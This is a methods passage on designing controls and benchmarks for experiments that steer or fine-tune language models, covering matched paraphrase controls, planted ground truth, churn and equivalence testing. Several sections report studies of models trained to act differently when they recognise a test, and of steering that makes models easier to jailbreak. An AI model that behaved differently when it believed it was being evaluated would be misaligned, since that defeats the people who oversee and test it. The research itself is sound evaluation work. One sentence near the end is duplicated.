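Yang and colleagues ran a positive and a negative control on the 100 patient descriptions in MedPerturb. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender as before but replaced the medical question with "Is this patient male?" The swap flipped 87% of answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 96% from the 70-billion-parameter one. Paraphrases matched to the swap flipped about 3% of the smaller model's answers and none of the larger model's. The difference was significant in both models on all five of the team's measures.

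These figures also show that the paraphrases barely affected the mechanism, since they rarely changed which gender the models inferred. The irrelevant sentence about a family member had a slightly larger effect, flipping about 6% of the smaller model's answers, although it contains no information about the patient's gender. Neither figure rules out other changes in meaning.

For the negative control, the team kept the question about gender but made each patient a year older. This had little effect on the larger model. In the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth, KL divergence, gave p = 0.046. By chance alone, five independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time. The five measures are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but one marginal result among them is not alarming.

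Both controls are easy to pass. A test that detects an excess of 84 percentage points may still miss an excess of two points, so a good positive control also includes weak effects of known size. The team simulated such effects. With the simulated effect set to zero, the tests were significant 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%, and no single test exceeded 7.5%. But the simulations gave both arms the same generic disturbance by design, so they show only that the statistics work when the control is well matched. They don't test whether the paraphrases were well matched.

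A single negative control also cannot show how often a test gives false positives. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), which checks published clinical findings against a separate health dataset, tests a set of unrelated exposures and outcomes and reports the share that come out significant. An experimenter studying gender could do the same with edits to the day of the appointment or the doctor's surname. The experimenter would need 29 independent negative controls, all with null results, to be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 10%.

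Each negative control, like a control vector, has to go through the same selection process as the intervention. Suppose a team tries a steering vector at ten layers and reports the best result. If each layer has a 5% false-positive rate and the results are independent, the team would find at least one false effect 40% of the time. A negative control run at only one layer would suggest a rate of 5%. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with a task where a method must pick the right answer from 100 options. If the method succeeds 90% of the time when the claim is true and 1% of the time under the negative control, a success is 90 times more likely when the claim is true. If the team's choices raise the control's success rate to 5%, the ratio falls to 18.

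Tests for the absence of a difference also need a positive control. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) examined whether simulated participants respond to an intervention as real people did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the equivalence test on three measures of intention, but a simulation in which the intervention had no effect would also have passed on all three. On beliefs about social norms, the intervention moved the simulated participants by 0.065 standard deviations and the human participants by 0.351. Before relying on an equivalence test, an experimenter should therefore apply it to a result known to be wrong and confirm that the result fails.

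### Planting the answer in a model

Researchers cannot check an estimate of how much a medical model depends on gender, because nobody knows the true amount. To test their method, they can train a known dependence, called *planted ground truth*, into a model and see whether the method finds it.

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model to write type hints (notes in Python code stating what kind of data a function handles) when it believed it was being tested, but not in ordinary use. They first trained it on documents that described it as behaving this way and as treating a certain cue as proof of a test. They then trained it to use type hints in test settings. Type hints are harmless and easy to count, so they gave the team a visible sign that the model believed it was being tested.

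The team then used a steering vector to suppress that recognition, and the model acted as if it were in ordinary use even when the cue was present. They had built the vector from the model before this training, so it could not have encoded the planted link between tests and type hints. This is good evidence that steering can work, at least on recognition that researchers trained into a model. A team using such a model should also ask it directly for type hints, to check that the vector hasn't just made it worse at writing them.

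Researchers also have to check the planted behaviour. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test. When they told the model it was not being tested, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on each of 14 sets of prompts. When they told it that it was being tested, the rate on a collection of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%. But on two sets of tasks that, unlike the training prompts, involved using tools, the sign appeared in only 6% and 0.4% of answers even when the model was told it was being tested, so a missing sign on those tasks is weak evidence about whether the model recognised a test.

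The sign was also more common on prompts where the original model had written that the question looked like a test item (rank correlation 0.42), but slightly less common where it had written that someone seemed to be evaluating its behaviour (−0.09). The second kind of recognition probably matters more for a study of safety tests.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried a steering vector from Hua and colleagues' work. Steering towards tests raised the rate of section signs on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering away from them lowered it to 0.2%. Yet the vector could not predict which answers would contain the sign. Measured just before the model started reasoning, the vector's median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.485, about the same as guessing. It reached 0.931 on one benchmark, but every prompt there began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word alone predicted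 the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without that comparison, the team might have concluded that the vector detected recognition.

Planted ground truth can also distinguish two models that give similar outputs for different reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts a steering angle from a photograph of the road. To find which parts of the image the network relied on, they searched for a small change to the image that would shift the predicted angle by a set amount, then mapped where the pixels changed.

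To test the method, the researchers placed a small patch in the top left of each image and trained two copies of the network. For one copy, the patch's brightness encoded the correct angle and the road was uninformative. For the other, the brightness was uninformative, so the copy had to use the road. The researchers confirmed that the training had worked. The patch-reliant copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the patch and barely changed when the road did.

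On 60 new images, the team set the patch to encode the original network's prediction, so both copies agreed with the original equally well and could not be told apart by comparing outputs. Their maps differed, however. The concentration on the patch was 3.5 times the level expected by chance in the patch-reliant copy's map and 0.7 times in the road-reliant copy's. The patch covered 4.9% of the image, so it contained about 17% of the patch-reliant copy's map. The method can therefore detect a false cue, although most of that map lay outside the patch, which was the only useful part of the image. Placing the patch where the road rarely appears may also have made the task easier. The team could not build an equivalent test for two other networks, which mark out lanes and the drivable area, so this evidence covers only the steering network.

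In a second test, Safaei and colleagues added a cue of increasing strength to the images and measured how far the maps moved from those for clean images. The distance grew steadily for all three networks. The team warns that any change to an image moves the map, so this dose-response curve alone doesn't show that the method detects the cue. A meaningless patch of increasing strength might have produced the same curve. An experimenter would need to run both series and show that the informative cue's curve rises faster. The same applies to a steering effect that grows with the vector's strength, because general damage also grows with strength.

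### Nominal strength and actual disturbance

Experimenters usually set a shift's strength by something easy to specify, such as the share of tokens changed or the length of a vector. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) show in *INCONVENIENT* that such a setting may not predict how much damage the shift does. They used tabular data instead of text, and fitted a linear model to each dataset to find every feature's coefficient, or weight in predicting the outcome. They then selected biased training samples in which a chosen feature's coefficient was larger, smaller or reversed. They trained standard prediction models on these samples and tested the models on representative data.

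Three settings were meant to control the severity of the bias: the size of the subset the selection started from, how informative the chosen feature was, and how far its coefficient moved. To compare the settings fairly, the team used 27 datasets that allowed shifts at every level. Smaller subsets reduced performance more, as expected, and so did distorting more informative features. In regression tasks, distorting one of the most informative features lowered R² (the share of variation the model explains) by 0.18 to 0.29, compared with less than 0.07 for one of the least informative.

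The size of the coefficient change was a less reliable guide to the damage. In classification tasks, amplifying a coefficient more did not consistently do more damage. In regression tasks, shrinking a coefficient slightly sometimes did more damage than shrinking it a lot. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues think this is probably because changing one coefficient also changed the others. The other coefficients typically changed by 26% to 61% of their original size in regression, depending on the type of shift, and by slightly more than 100% in classification.

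Language models may respond just as unevenly, so doubling the length of a steering vector may not double its effect. This is another reason to match a control to the intervention by how much each changes the model's outputs.

Matching the number of changed tokens did not make the control benign when Yang and colleagues repeated the study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large. They compared the probability of denying treatment between 28 pairs of demographic groups, and 13 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple tests. Paraphrases that changed as many tokens as each demographic edit had a significant effect in all 28 comparisons. By this measure, the control was more disruptive than the intervention.

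The team concluded that GPT-2 Large is sensitive to any edit. But their test measured the average signed change in probability, so paraphrases that raised the probability for some patients and lowered it equally for others would have cancelled out. The paraphrases must have shifted the probability consistently in one direction, which suggests that the rewording may have changed the meaning. For example, a more formal description might make a patient's pain sound less urgent. An experimenter who sees this pattern should examine the paraphrases before using them as a control.

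### When the shift breaks the measuring instrument

Many experiments use another model or a classifier to score the outcome, and a benign shift can distort the scores even if it doesn't change the behaviour. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested a score that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a prompt is harmful. They rewrote both harmful and harmless prompts in ways meant to preserve the meaning. If they had rewritten only the harmful ones, the score could have separated the two groups by traces of the rewriting.

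In the table, AUROC measures how well the score ranks the prompts, and F1 measures how well it classifies them at a fixed threshold. The last column gives F1 after the team reset the threshold using a labelled sample of the altered prompts.

| Prompts | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
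| Translated and returned to English | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

After paraphrasing, a randomly chosen harmful prompt still scored higher than a harmless one 86% of the time, but F1 with the original threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.734. Most of this loss seems to come from the weaker ranking, because resetting the threshold for paraphrased prompts recovered only 0.035 of the 0.191 lost (last column). This qualifies Luo and colleagues' conclusion that thresholds fail before rankings.

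Round-trip translation did no harm, so two edits meant to preserve meaning can affect an instrument very differently. Suppose a team counts harmful answers with a classifier and uses paraphrased prompts as its control. If the paraphrases lead to differently worded answers that the classifier mislabels, the count will change even though the model is no more or less harmful. Subtracting the control then adds an error to the estimate. The team can check for this problem by having people label a sample of answers from every arm and comparing the classifier's accuracy across arms.

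### Controls that are too harsh or too mild

A control can fail in either direction. Suppose that a gender swap flips 14% of answers, 10 points of which come from generic disturbance and 4 from gender, and ignore any overlap between the two. The estimated effect of gender then depends on the control:

| Control | Answers flipped by the control | Estimated effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Well-matched paraphrase | 10% | 4 points |
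| Paraphrase that also alters the medical meaning | 13% | 1 point |
| Edit that is too mild | 5% | 9 points |

As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, rewording a medical description can make the patient seem less reliable or another diagnosis more plausible. The model may then be right to change its answer, but the experiment counts the change as generic disturbance. This makes the test conservative. A significant result against such a control is more convincing, but a null result means only that the outcome was indistinguishable from the control, so there may still be an effect.

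A control that is too mild makes the test *lenient*. In the example, if gender had no effect, the swap would still flip 10% of answers and the mild edit 5%, so gender would appear to have an effect of 5 percentage points. With such a control, a null result is more informative than a significant one, provided the test had enough data to detect a difference.

Reviewers can read the paraphrases and remove those that change the meaning. They should do this without knowing which answers flipped, or they will tend to blame the paraphrases that led to flips. They may also disagree about what counts as harmless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests language models that grade answers, using edits that should change the grade and edits that should not. Agreement was at least 0.971 for most types of control edit, but elaboration was contested. A longer answer might deserve the same grade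 because it makes the same points, or a better one because it explains them more fully.

Whether a control is mild also depends on the intervention. The irrelevant sentence in MedPerturb was far smaller than the style edits, so it was a lenient control for them. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significantly larger effect than that sentence in any of 60 tests. Yang and colleagues consider this strong evidence against a specific gender effect. But the sentence can change more of the text than a gender swap does, so it may be a harsh control for such a small edit. When the team asked the smaller Llama about the patient's gender, the sentence flipped about 6% of answers, while the one-year change in age flipped none.

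An experimenter who cannot build a perfectly matched control can use one that is probably too mild and another that is probably too harsh. An intervention that changes the results more than both controls do probably has a specific effect, and there is little sign of one if it changes them no more than either control does. If the result lies in between, the experimenter has to decide which control is the fairer match. Uncertain language fell in between on the question about managing at home. In the smaller Llama, it flipped more answers than the irrelevant sentence did, but no more than the paraphrases. Most of those paraphrases changed fewer tokens than the uncertain language did, which made an effect easier to find, but any changes in their medical meaning would have made it harder.

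## Choosing and reporting general-capability benchmarks

Capability benchmarks show whether a benign-shift control harms the model about as much as the intervention does, but a single benchmark can make a poor control look well matched. For example, removing a chosen vector and removing a random one might each lower a model's score on history and chemistry questions by two points, while only the chosen vector's removal damages the model's ability to do long calculations.

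A common choice is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. A model can answer each one with a single letter, so a slight loss of reliability lowers its score only slightly. Errors accumulate in long solutions. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 30-step calculation without error 74% of the time. If its reliability per step falls to 97%, it does so only 40% of the time, while its accuracy on one-step questions falls by only two points.

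### Training on another model's answers

Experiments on fine-tuning show how much a knowledge test can miss. Researchers trained "student" models on answers that other models, the "teachers", gave to everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Developers might use such training on a model that avoids trying the behaviour they want to reinforce, but it often makes the student less capable, and the researchers wanted to know why. They then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval (which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and a set of olympiad problems.

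The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems. Within MATH-500, the losses were larger on harder problems. Filtering the mathematical questions out of the training data did not change these results. A team that tested only knowledge and instruction following would have concluded that the training did no general damage.

Samples of 200 questions can reveal large losses but not small ones. The precision depends on churn, the share of questions answered correctly in one condition but not the other. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared models with compressed versions that store the weights less precisely, and found a typical churn of 14% on both MMLU and MATH. At that rate, 200 questions give a standard error of √(0.14/200), or 2.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 5.2 points either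 way. A student whose MMLU score stayed the same might therefore have lost five points in true accuracy, and one student's four-point fall in mathematics could be noise. Fine-tuning may cause more churn than compression, which would widen the interval.

Losses in mathematics varied greatly with the pairing of student and teacher, and copying a weak teacher explains only part of this. A line fitted to all the pairs reached zero loss only where the teacher scored about 13 points higher than the student, so it predicts a loss even when the two are equally able. That fit depended mostly on the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and tended to make the students trained on their answers worse. Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger models.

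The researchers tentatively conclude that the training pushed students into a style of reasoning they were bad at using. As a comparison, they trained models on the models' own answers, written in the voice of a pirate. This caused little or no loss except on IFEval, where talking like a pirate breaks some of the instructions. Unusual text and further training therefore do not by themselves explain the losses in mathematics. A small amount of training on a student's own earlier answers to ordinary chat requests usually restored most of its performance. A lower benchmark score can mean that a model has stopped using an ability it still has, so experimenters should not describe every such loss as permanent damage.

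### A loss confined to one context

Another possible explanation was that the training had acted like random noise in the weights, which should make a model worse at everything. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mixture of the student's own earlier answers, labeled Mode A, and the teacher's answers, labeled Mode B. The label appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

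The students then did worse on the benchmarks in Mode B but not in Mode A, although the weights were the same in both. General damage to the weights would have lowered both scores. Half of the examples trained the student to keep its own style in Mode A, so the result does not mean that ordinary training on a teacher's answers would spare some contexts. This experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, two Qwen students showed the same pattern, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama got worse in both modes. The researchers suggest that the Llama may have struggled to distinguish its own answers from those of its teacher, a smaller Llama.

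A team that measured such a student's refusals in Mode B and its mathematics in Mode A would find no loss of capability and might attribute the whole change in refusals to the mechanism being tested. Benchmarks should therefore run in the same context as the target test, with the same system prompt and setting for whether the model reasons before it answers.

### Which abilities to cover

A useful set of benchmarks covers abilities that can fail separately:

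| Ability | Possible test | Damage that the other tests might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Forgotten or altered facts |
| Multi-step reasoning | The harder levels of MATH-500 | Small errors that accumulate |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Ignored limits on length or format |
| Long outputs | Reports of 1,000 tokens or more | Repetition or digression late in an answer |
| Tool use | When2Call | Unnecessary or missing tool calls |

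Experimenters most often neglect the last two rows. A test of whether a model can read a long document does not show whether it can write one, and a fluency score based on the first hundred words cannot detect an answer that later becomes repetitive. Tool use can change without any loss of knowledge, as it did when Dong and colleagues steered models to be more willing to act. A team that cannot test every row should prioritise the abilities its target test depends on. For example, a team measuring misbehaviour in long tasks with software tools needs to check whether the model can still complete such tasks.

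### A test close to the target

General benchmarks can also miss damage to behaviour that resembles the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering against overrefusal, the tendency of models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested for side effects on general ability, using MMLU, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and a measure of fluency. They also tested whether the model still refused truly harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak, a text designed to get around safety training, at the start. They reviewed 12 earlier works on steering and found that eight had checked fluency or benchmark accuracy, two had checked a closely related behaviour, and none had checked that behaviour under altered prompts.

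The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with two of the five steering methods. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Unsteered | Linear probe | Partial orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmless requests (target) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MMLU | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

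General ability barely changed, but the steered models were much easier to jailbreak, even though the training examples or the way the vector was built had included a safeguard for refusals of harmful requests. The pattern held in all four models, with smaller falls in the other three. Damage did show up on a general benchmark in one case, where a supervised steering vector lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33.

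Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation specific to the steering. A jailbreak moves the model's activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also increases compliance with disguised harmful ones. The stable benchmark scores make a general loss of ability an unlikely cause. But the changes were measured against the unsteered model, so they do not show how much a random vector of similar strength would weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé would need that comparison to separate the effect of their vectors from the fragility of the resistance itself.

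A steering vector can affect safety even when its purpose seems unrelated. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a vector that makes Qwen2.5-7B's answers more concise raised the average success rate of attacks on the model. Experimenters therefore cannot rely on intuition alone to decide which tests they can safely omit.

 The two behaviours seem to have little in common, so experimenters cannot rely on intuition alone to decide which tests are safe to omit.

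For the team that removes a test-recognition vector and counts refusals, a suitable nearby task would be labelling requests as harmful or harmless. Recognising a test should not affect the labels. But if the model has become worse at identifying harm, it may refuse less for that reason, and MMLU would probably not reveal the decline.

### Measuring many behaviours at once

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl, measure side effects more broadly. They steered three small models to refuse less, to show less bias or to make fewer unsupported claims, using five methods. They then tested each steered model on 18 datasets that also cover reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as flattery. Their summary of the side effects, which they call *entanglement*, is

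entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ<sub>d</sub> (y<sub>d</sub><sup>steered</sup> − y<sub>d</sub>)²]

where y<sub>d</sub> is the unsteered score on dataset d, and n is the number of datasets outside the target area. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If two of four scores change by +10 and −10 points and the others stay the same, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 7.1 points.

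Testing only reasoning would have missed nearly all of the side effects of steering. Entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2%, while social behaviours got worse by up to 76%. Steering against refusal lowered scores on everyday moral judgements by up to 26%. Steering against unsupported claims shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

Reasoning stayed stable partly because of the study's design. The main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, like the MMLU questions on which the students of other models lost little. Siu and colleagues also discarded any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, overall entanglement often more than doubled when they steered refusal or unsupported claims.

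Sampling noise also inflates entanglement, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once they are squared. With 200 questions per dataset and 14% churn, an edit with no effect on average accuracy would still produce an entanglement of about 2.6 points. Calculating entanglement for a benign-shift control would show how much of the edit's entanglement comes from noise and general disturbance.

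### Ceilings, floors and faulty questions

A benchmark cannot show much capability loss if the model already scores near the minimum. Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, scored 0.29 on MMLU before any steering. Guessing among four options gives 0.25, so a total loss of knowledge would have lowered its score by only about four points. On GSM8K it scored 0.00, mainly because it did not format its answers as the scoring required. Its unchanged scores on these two tests are therefore almost no evidence that steering was harmless. More lenient marking of the math answers gave similar results with and without steering, which is better evidence.

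A test may also be so easy that a damaged model still scores well. Singh describes MMLU as saturated for the stronger models that GPQA, a harder set of science questions, was designed to challenge. The same test can therefore be too hard for a small model and too easy for a large one. The experimenter should run the unmodified model first and prefer tests on which it scores between roughly 40% and 80%.

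Difficulty within a benchmark matters too. The students that copied other models lost more on the harder levels of MATH-500, so testing only the easiest level would have understated the loss.

Faulty questions limit how high a capable model can score. If 8% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 92%, and one at 91% has almost no room to improve. Before using a benchmark, a team can check the official answers to a sample of the questions its best model gets wrong. Any faulty questions should be removed for all three arms before comparing them. Questions that appeared in the training data can hide a loss of capability, because a model may still recall a memorised answer after it has lost the ability to work it out.

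### The same strength in every arm

The team should run every benchmark in the unmodified, control and intervention arms, with the intervention at the same strength as in the target test. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, show why strength matters. They tested 23 methods, including steering, prompting and fine-tuning, for making two Gemma-2 models mention a given concept, and ran most of the steering methods at 14 strengths. For each setting they measured 11 side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, fluency, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

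Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. At the strength that gave the best overall results, one of the most effective methods raised the larger model's score for expressing the concept by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the 11 other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects on average.

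Weak steering sometimes improved other scores, but in a test on MMLU, reversing the vector eliminated the gains or turned them into losses. A team that measured its target at full steering strength and its benchmarks at a lower strength could therefore report a gain in ability when the full-strength intervention caused a loss.

Averages can also hide a severe loss. If the 11 measures worsen by an average of 5%, each may have worsened by 5%, or one may have worsened by 55% while the rest stayed the same. Experimenters should report each benchmark's result separately, even if they also give an average.

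The damage from steering also depended on the language of the test. In the smaller Gemma, steering with a simple difference between average activations increased expression of the concept by 0.31 both in English and in four other languages. But the answers' relevance to the question fell by 0.61 in the other languages, compared with 0.27 in English. An experiment that measured its target in Korean would have understated the damage if it had used English benchmarks.

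Yang, Jiang and colleagues built a control vector from the same training examples after shuffling the labels. Unless the experimenter rescales it, such a vector may be much shorter than the real one, because the averages of two random groups tend to be similar.

### The rule that extracts the answer

A benchmark score also depends on how software finds the answer in a model's text. One rule might accept a number only after a set phrase, while another takes the last number in the response. Singh applied two different rules to the same GSM8K responses from one model, and the reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566. This is one model on one task, but the 33-point difference is larger than any compression effect Singh measured.

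An intervention can produce a similar error by changing how a model formats its answers. Suppose a model solves 70% of math problems in both the control and intervention arms, but the software fails to find an answer in 2% of control responses and 12% of intervention responses. The measured scores will be about 69% and 62%. Using the same extraction rule in both arms does not prevent this, because the rule works better on the format of the control responses.

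A team should therefore score the responses with both a strict and a lenient rule, and report how often each finds no answer. If the gap between the arms appears only under the strict rule, the intervention has probably affected formatting. That may still matter to users, but the team should report it under instruction following.

Some benchmarks avoid answer extraction by comparing the probabilities the model gives each option. Yang, Jiang and colleagues scored MMLU this way but let the models write up to 1,024 tokens for mathematics. Comparing probabilities removes formatting errors, but it hides any damage that appears only when the model has to write a full answer.

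### What to print for each arm

Two conditions with the same accuracy may still differ on many questions. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 GSM8K questions and found accuracies of 74.3% and 73.7%. Between the first version and the second, 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, 145 showed no change in accuracy, but in 128 of those the compressed model and its original got different questions right. Singh therefore recommends reporting churn, the share of answers that switch between right and wrong, alongside the change in accuracy, and publishing each model's answer to every question so others can repeat the analysis.

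The table below uses invented figures to apply this to the team that removed a vector for test recognition. The last column gives the changes from the control to the intervention. For refusals, "lost" means the model refused under the control but complied under the intervention.

| Measure (number of items) | Unmodified | Control | Intervention | Intervention minus control (95% interval) | Lost / gained |
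|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, target (500) | 80% | 74% | 55% | −19 (−23.2 to −14.8) | 23% / 4% |
| Labelling harmful requests (500) | 91% | 90% | 89% | −1 (−3.3 to 1.3) | 4% / 3% |
| Knowledge (2,000) | 70% | 68% | 67% | −1 (−2.6 to 0.6) | 7.5% / 6.5% |
| Mathematics, strict extraction (1,000) | 62% | 60% | 57% | −3 (−5.5 to −0.5) | 10% / 7% |
| Mathematics, lenient extraction (1,000) | 64% | 62% | 61% | −1 (−3.5 to 1.5) | 8.5% / 7.5% |
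| Instruction following (500) | 75% | 73% | 73% | 0 (−2.6 to 2.6) | 4.5% / 4.5% |
| Coherent long answers (300) | 86% | 84% | 82% | −2 (−5.9 to 1.9) | 7% / 5% |
| Tool use (400) | 68% | 66% | 67% | +1 (−2.2 to 4.2) | 5% / 6% |

Below such a table, the team should state the layer and strength of the edit, the number of control vectors, the system prompt, the sampling settings and both extraction rules. If it used several control vectors, it should also give the range of their results, because an average could hide one vector that did far more damage than the others.

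## Fixing tolerances before the results are seen

In the invented results for the team that removed a test-recognition vector, the model scored one point lower on knowledge under the intervention than under the control. The 95% interval ran from −2.6 to 0.6 points, so the loss was not statistically significant. That does not show that the model kept its knowledge, because the data are also compatible with a loss of 2.5 points. To call a loss negligible, the team must set a tolerance, the largest loss it would neglect, and show that the true loss is probably smaller. It should set the tolerance before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one that the results already satisfy.

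### Why a non-significant drop proves little

Suppose a team asks a model the same 20 questions in both arms. Three answers go from right under the control to wrong under the intervention, and none go the other way, so accuracy falls by 15 points. McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction, gives p = 0.25, so the team could truthfully report "no significant drop". With fewer questions, the team would have been even more likely to get that result. A standard that accepts non-significance as proof of preserved ability therefore favours small experiments.

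Singh analysed 1,398 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals from a public leaderboard archive. Many covered a single MMLU subject and so used relatively few questions. The compressed model differed significantly from the original in 26.5% of comparisons, and in 4.9% the data ruled out a difference of 2 points or more. About 69% met neither condition. In a newer set of 309 comparisons from one vendor, that share was 78%. For most of these comparisons, the lack of a significant difference meant only that the test was too small to determine whether compression had a meaningful effect.

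### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A *non-inferiority test* checks whether a loss is smaller than the tolerance, m. The experimenter calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and concludes that the model is non-inferior if the lower limit is above −m. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the test uses only the lower limit, and a 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each limit.

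An *equivalence test*, usually called TOST (for "two one-sided tests"), also requires the upper limit to be below +m, so the whole 90% interval must lie between −m and +m. The table shows how the conclusions combine when the tolerance is 2 points.

| 90% interval for the change | Significant loss? | Conclusion about the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to 0.6 | No | Equivalent |
| −1.7 to −0.3 | Yes | Equivalent: there is a loss, but it is negligible |
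| −1.2 to 3.0 | No | Non-inferior, but perhaps better by more than 2 points |
| −3.1 to 1.1 | No | Inconclusive |
| −5.1 to −2.9 | Yes | The loss exceeds the tolerance |

The results in the second row are compatible because a large enough test can detect a difference too small to matter. Singh's counts imply that 11 of the 1,707 comparisons were both significantly different and equivalent within 2 points.

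To show that an edit did not harm a model, a team can test whether the edited model is non-inferior to the unmodified one, since an improvement would not be a problem. Showing that a benign-shift control matches the intervention requires an equivalence test instead, because the control can be too mild or too harsh.

The invented results look less reassuring under these tests. Only one of the seven benchmarks had a significant difference between the control and the intervention, but none shows equivalence with a tolerance of 2 points. The 90% interval for knowledge, −2.4 to 0.4, extends slightly beyond that tolerance. Tool use comes closest to passing because its interval, −1.7 to 3.7, establishes non-inferiority, but the control may have damaged tool use more than the intervention did.

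### How many questions a tolerance requires

The number of questions depends on the tolerance and on the churn. For each question, let d be −1 if the answer goes from right to wrong between the two conditions, +1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 if it stays right or stays wrong. The average of d is the change in accuracy, δ. Since d² equals 1 exactly when the answer switches between right and wrong, the average of d² is the churn, p<sub>d</sub>. The variance of d is therefore

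Var(d) = p<sub>d</sub> − δ²

If the true change is zero, the variance equals the churn, and the standard error over n questions is s = √(p<sub>d</sub>/n).

The model passes the non-inferiority test if the observed change minus z<sub>a</sub>s is above −m, where z<sub>a</sub> is 1.6449 for a 5% error rate. When the true change is zero, the observed change will be above −z<sub>b</sub>s in 80% of experiments, where z<sub>b</sub> is 0.8416. The test therefore has 80% power (an 80% chance of passing when the model really is unchanged) if m = (z<sub>a</sub> + z<sub>b</sub>)s. Replacing s with √(p<sub>d</sub>/n) and solving for n gives

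n = ((z<sub>a</sub> + z<sub>b</sub>) √p<sub>d</sub> / m)²

With Singh's 14% churn for MMLU and a tolerance of 2 points, p<sub>d</sub> is 0.14, m is 0.02 and n is 2,164.

Singh presents 2,164 as the number of questions that gives an equivalence test 80% power at a true difference of zero, but it gives that power only to the one-sided test. For equivalence, the observed change must also not be too high, and random error is as likely to push it up as down. With 2,164 questions, 20% of experiments would fail at the lower limit and another 20% at the upper one, so the power is only 60%. For 80% power, only 10% of experiments can fail at each limit, which requires z<sub>b</sub> = 1.2816 and 2,998 questions. Singh correctly explains in the appendix why z<sub>a</sub> takes its one-sided value, but leaves z<sub>b</sub> at 0.8416. If the aim is equivalence, all the sample sizes in the paper need the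 same correction, an increase of about 39%.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Questions for non-inferiority | Questions for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,037 |
| All benchmarks pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

These figures assume a tolerance of 2 points. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions needed. GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many questions, because fewer of its answers changed.

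By Singh's calculation, a team needs 2,164 questions if it pairs the two arms' MMLU answers and 7,727 if it treats the two scores as independent samples. Without pairing, the variance is 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, instead of the churn. Pairing requires both arms to answer the same questions and the team to keep every answer.

A true loss also increases the number of questions needed. If the model has lost 1 point and the tolerance is 2, the true loss is only 1 point below the limit, and the one-sided test needs about 8,656 questions. A team that expects its intervention to do slightly more damage than the control should plan for a larger test set.

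Some benchmarks are too small for the tolerance a team wants. MATH-500 has 500 problems, and Singh's median churn for mathematics was also about 14%. At that rate, an equivalence test on all 500 problems has 80% power only if the tolerance is at least 4.9 points.

A team that steers or fine-tunes a model should use a pilot to measure its own churn, meaning the number of answers that switch between right and wrong. A script can print this number without the direction of the switches, so that the team doesn't learn which arm performed better.

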